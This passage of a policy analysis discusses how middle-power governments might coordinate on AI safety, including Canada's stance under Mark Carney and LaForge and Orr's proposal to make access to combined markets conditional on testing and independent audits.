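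Neither call asks governments to build labs. The proposed agency could become the global body Bengio wants to connect to his network, and its wide membership would help answer the complaint about exclusion. The agency would be a poor choice for the umbrella organisation, because governments outside the alliance would have a say over the labs' secrets.

Some governments are also open to other arrangements. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, supported the September call, but in June he had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. At a meeting in Ottawa that month, one policy adviser predicted that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the bargaining power.

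Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think middle powers could gain power over AI companies by acting together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal to let AI companies sell in the participating countries' combined markets only if the companies accept testing and independent audits. Governments could do this without a frontier lab or $500 billion, and the same partners could later decide whether to fund labs together. LaForge and Orr want the governments to agree on a common position before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.
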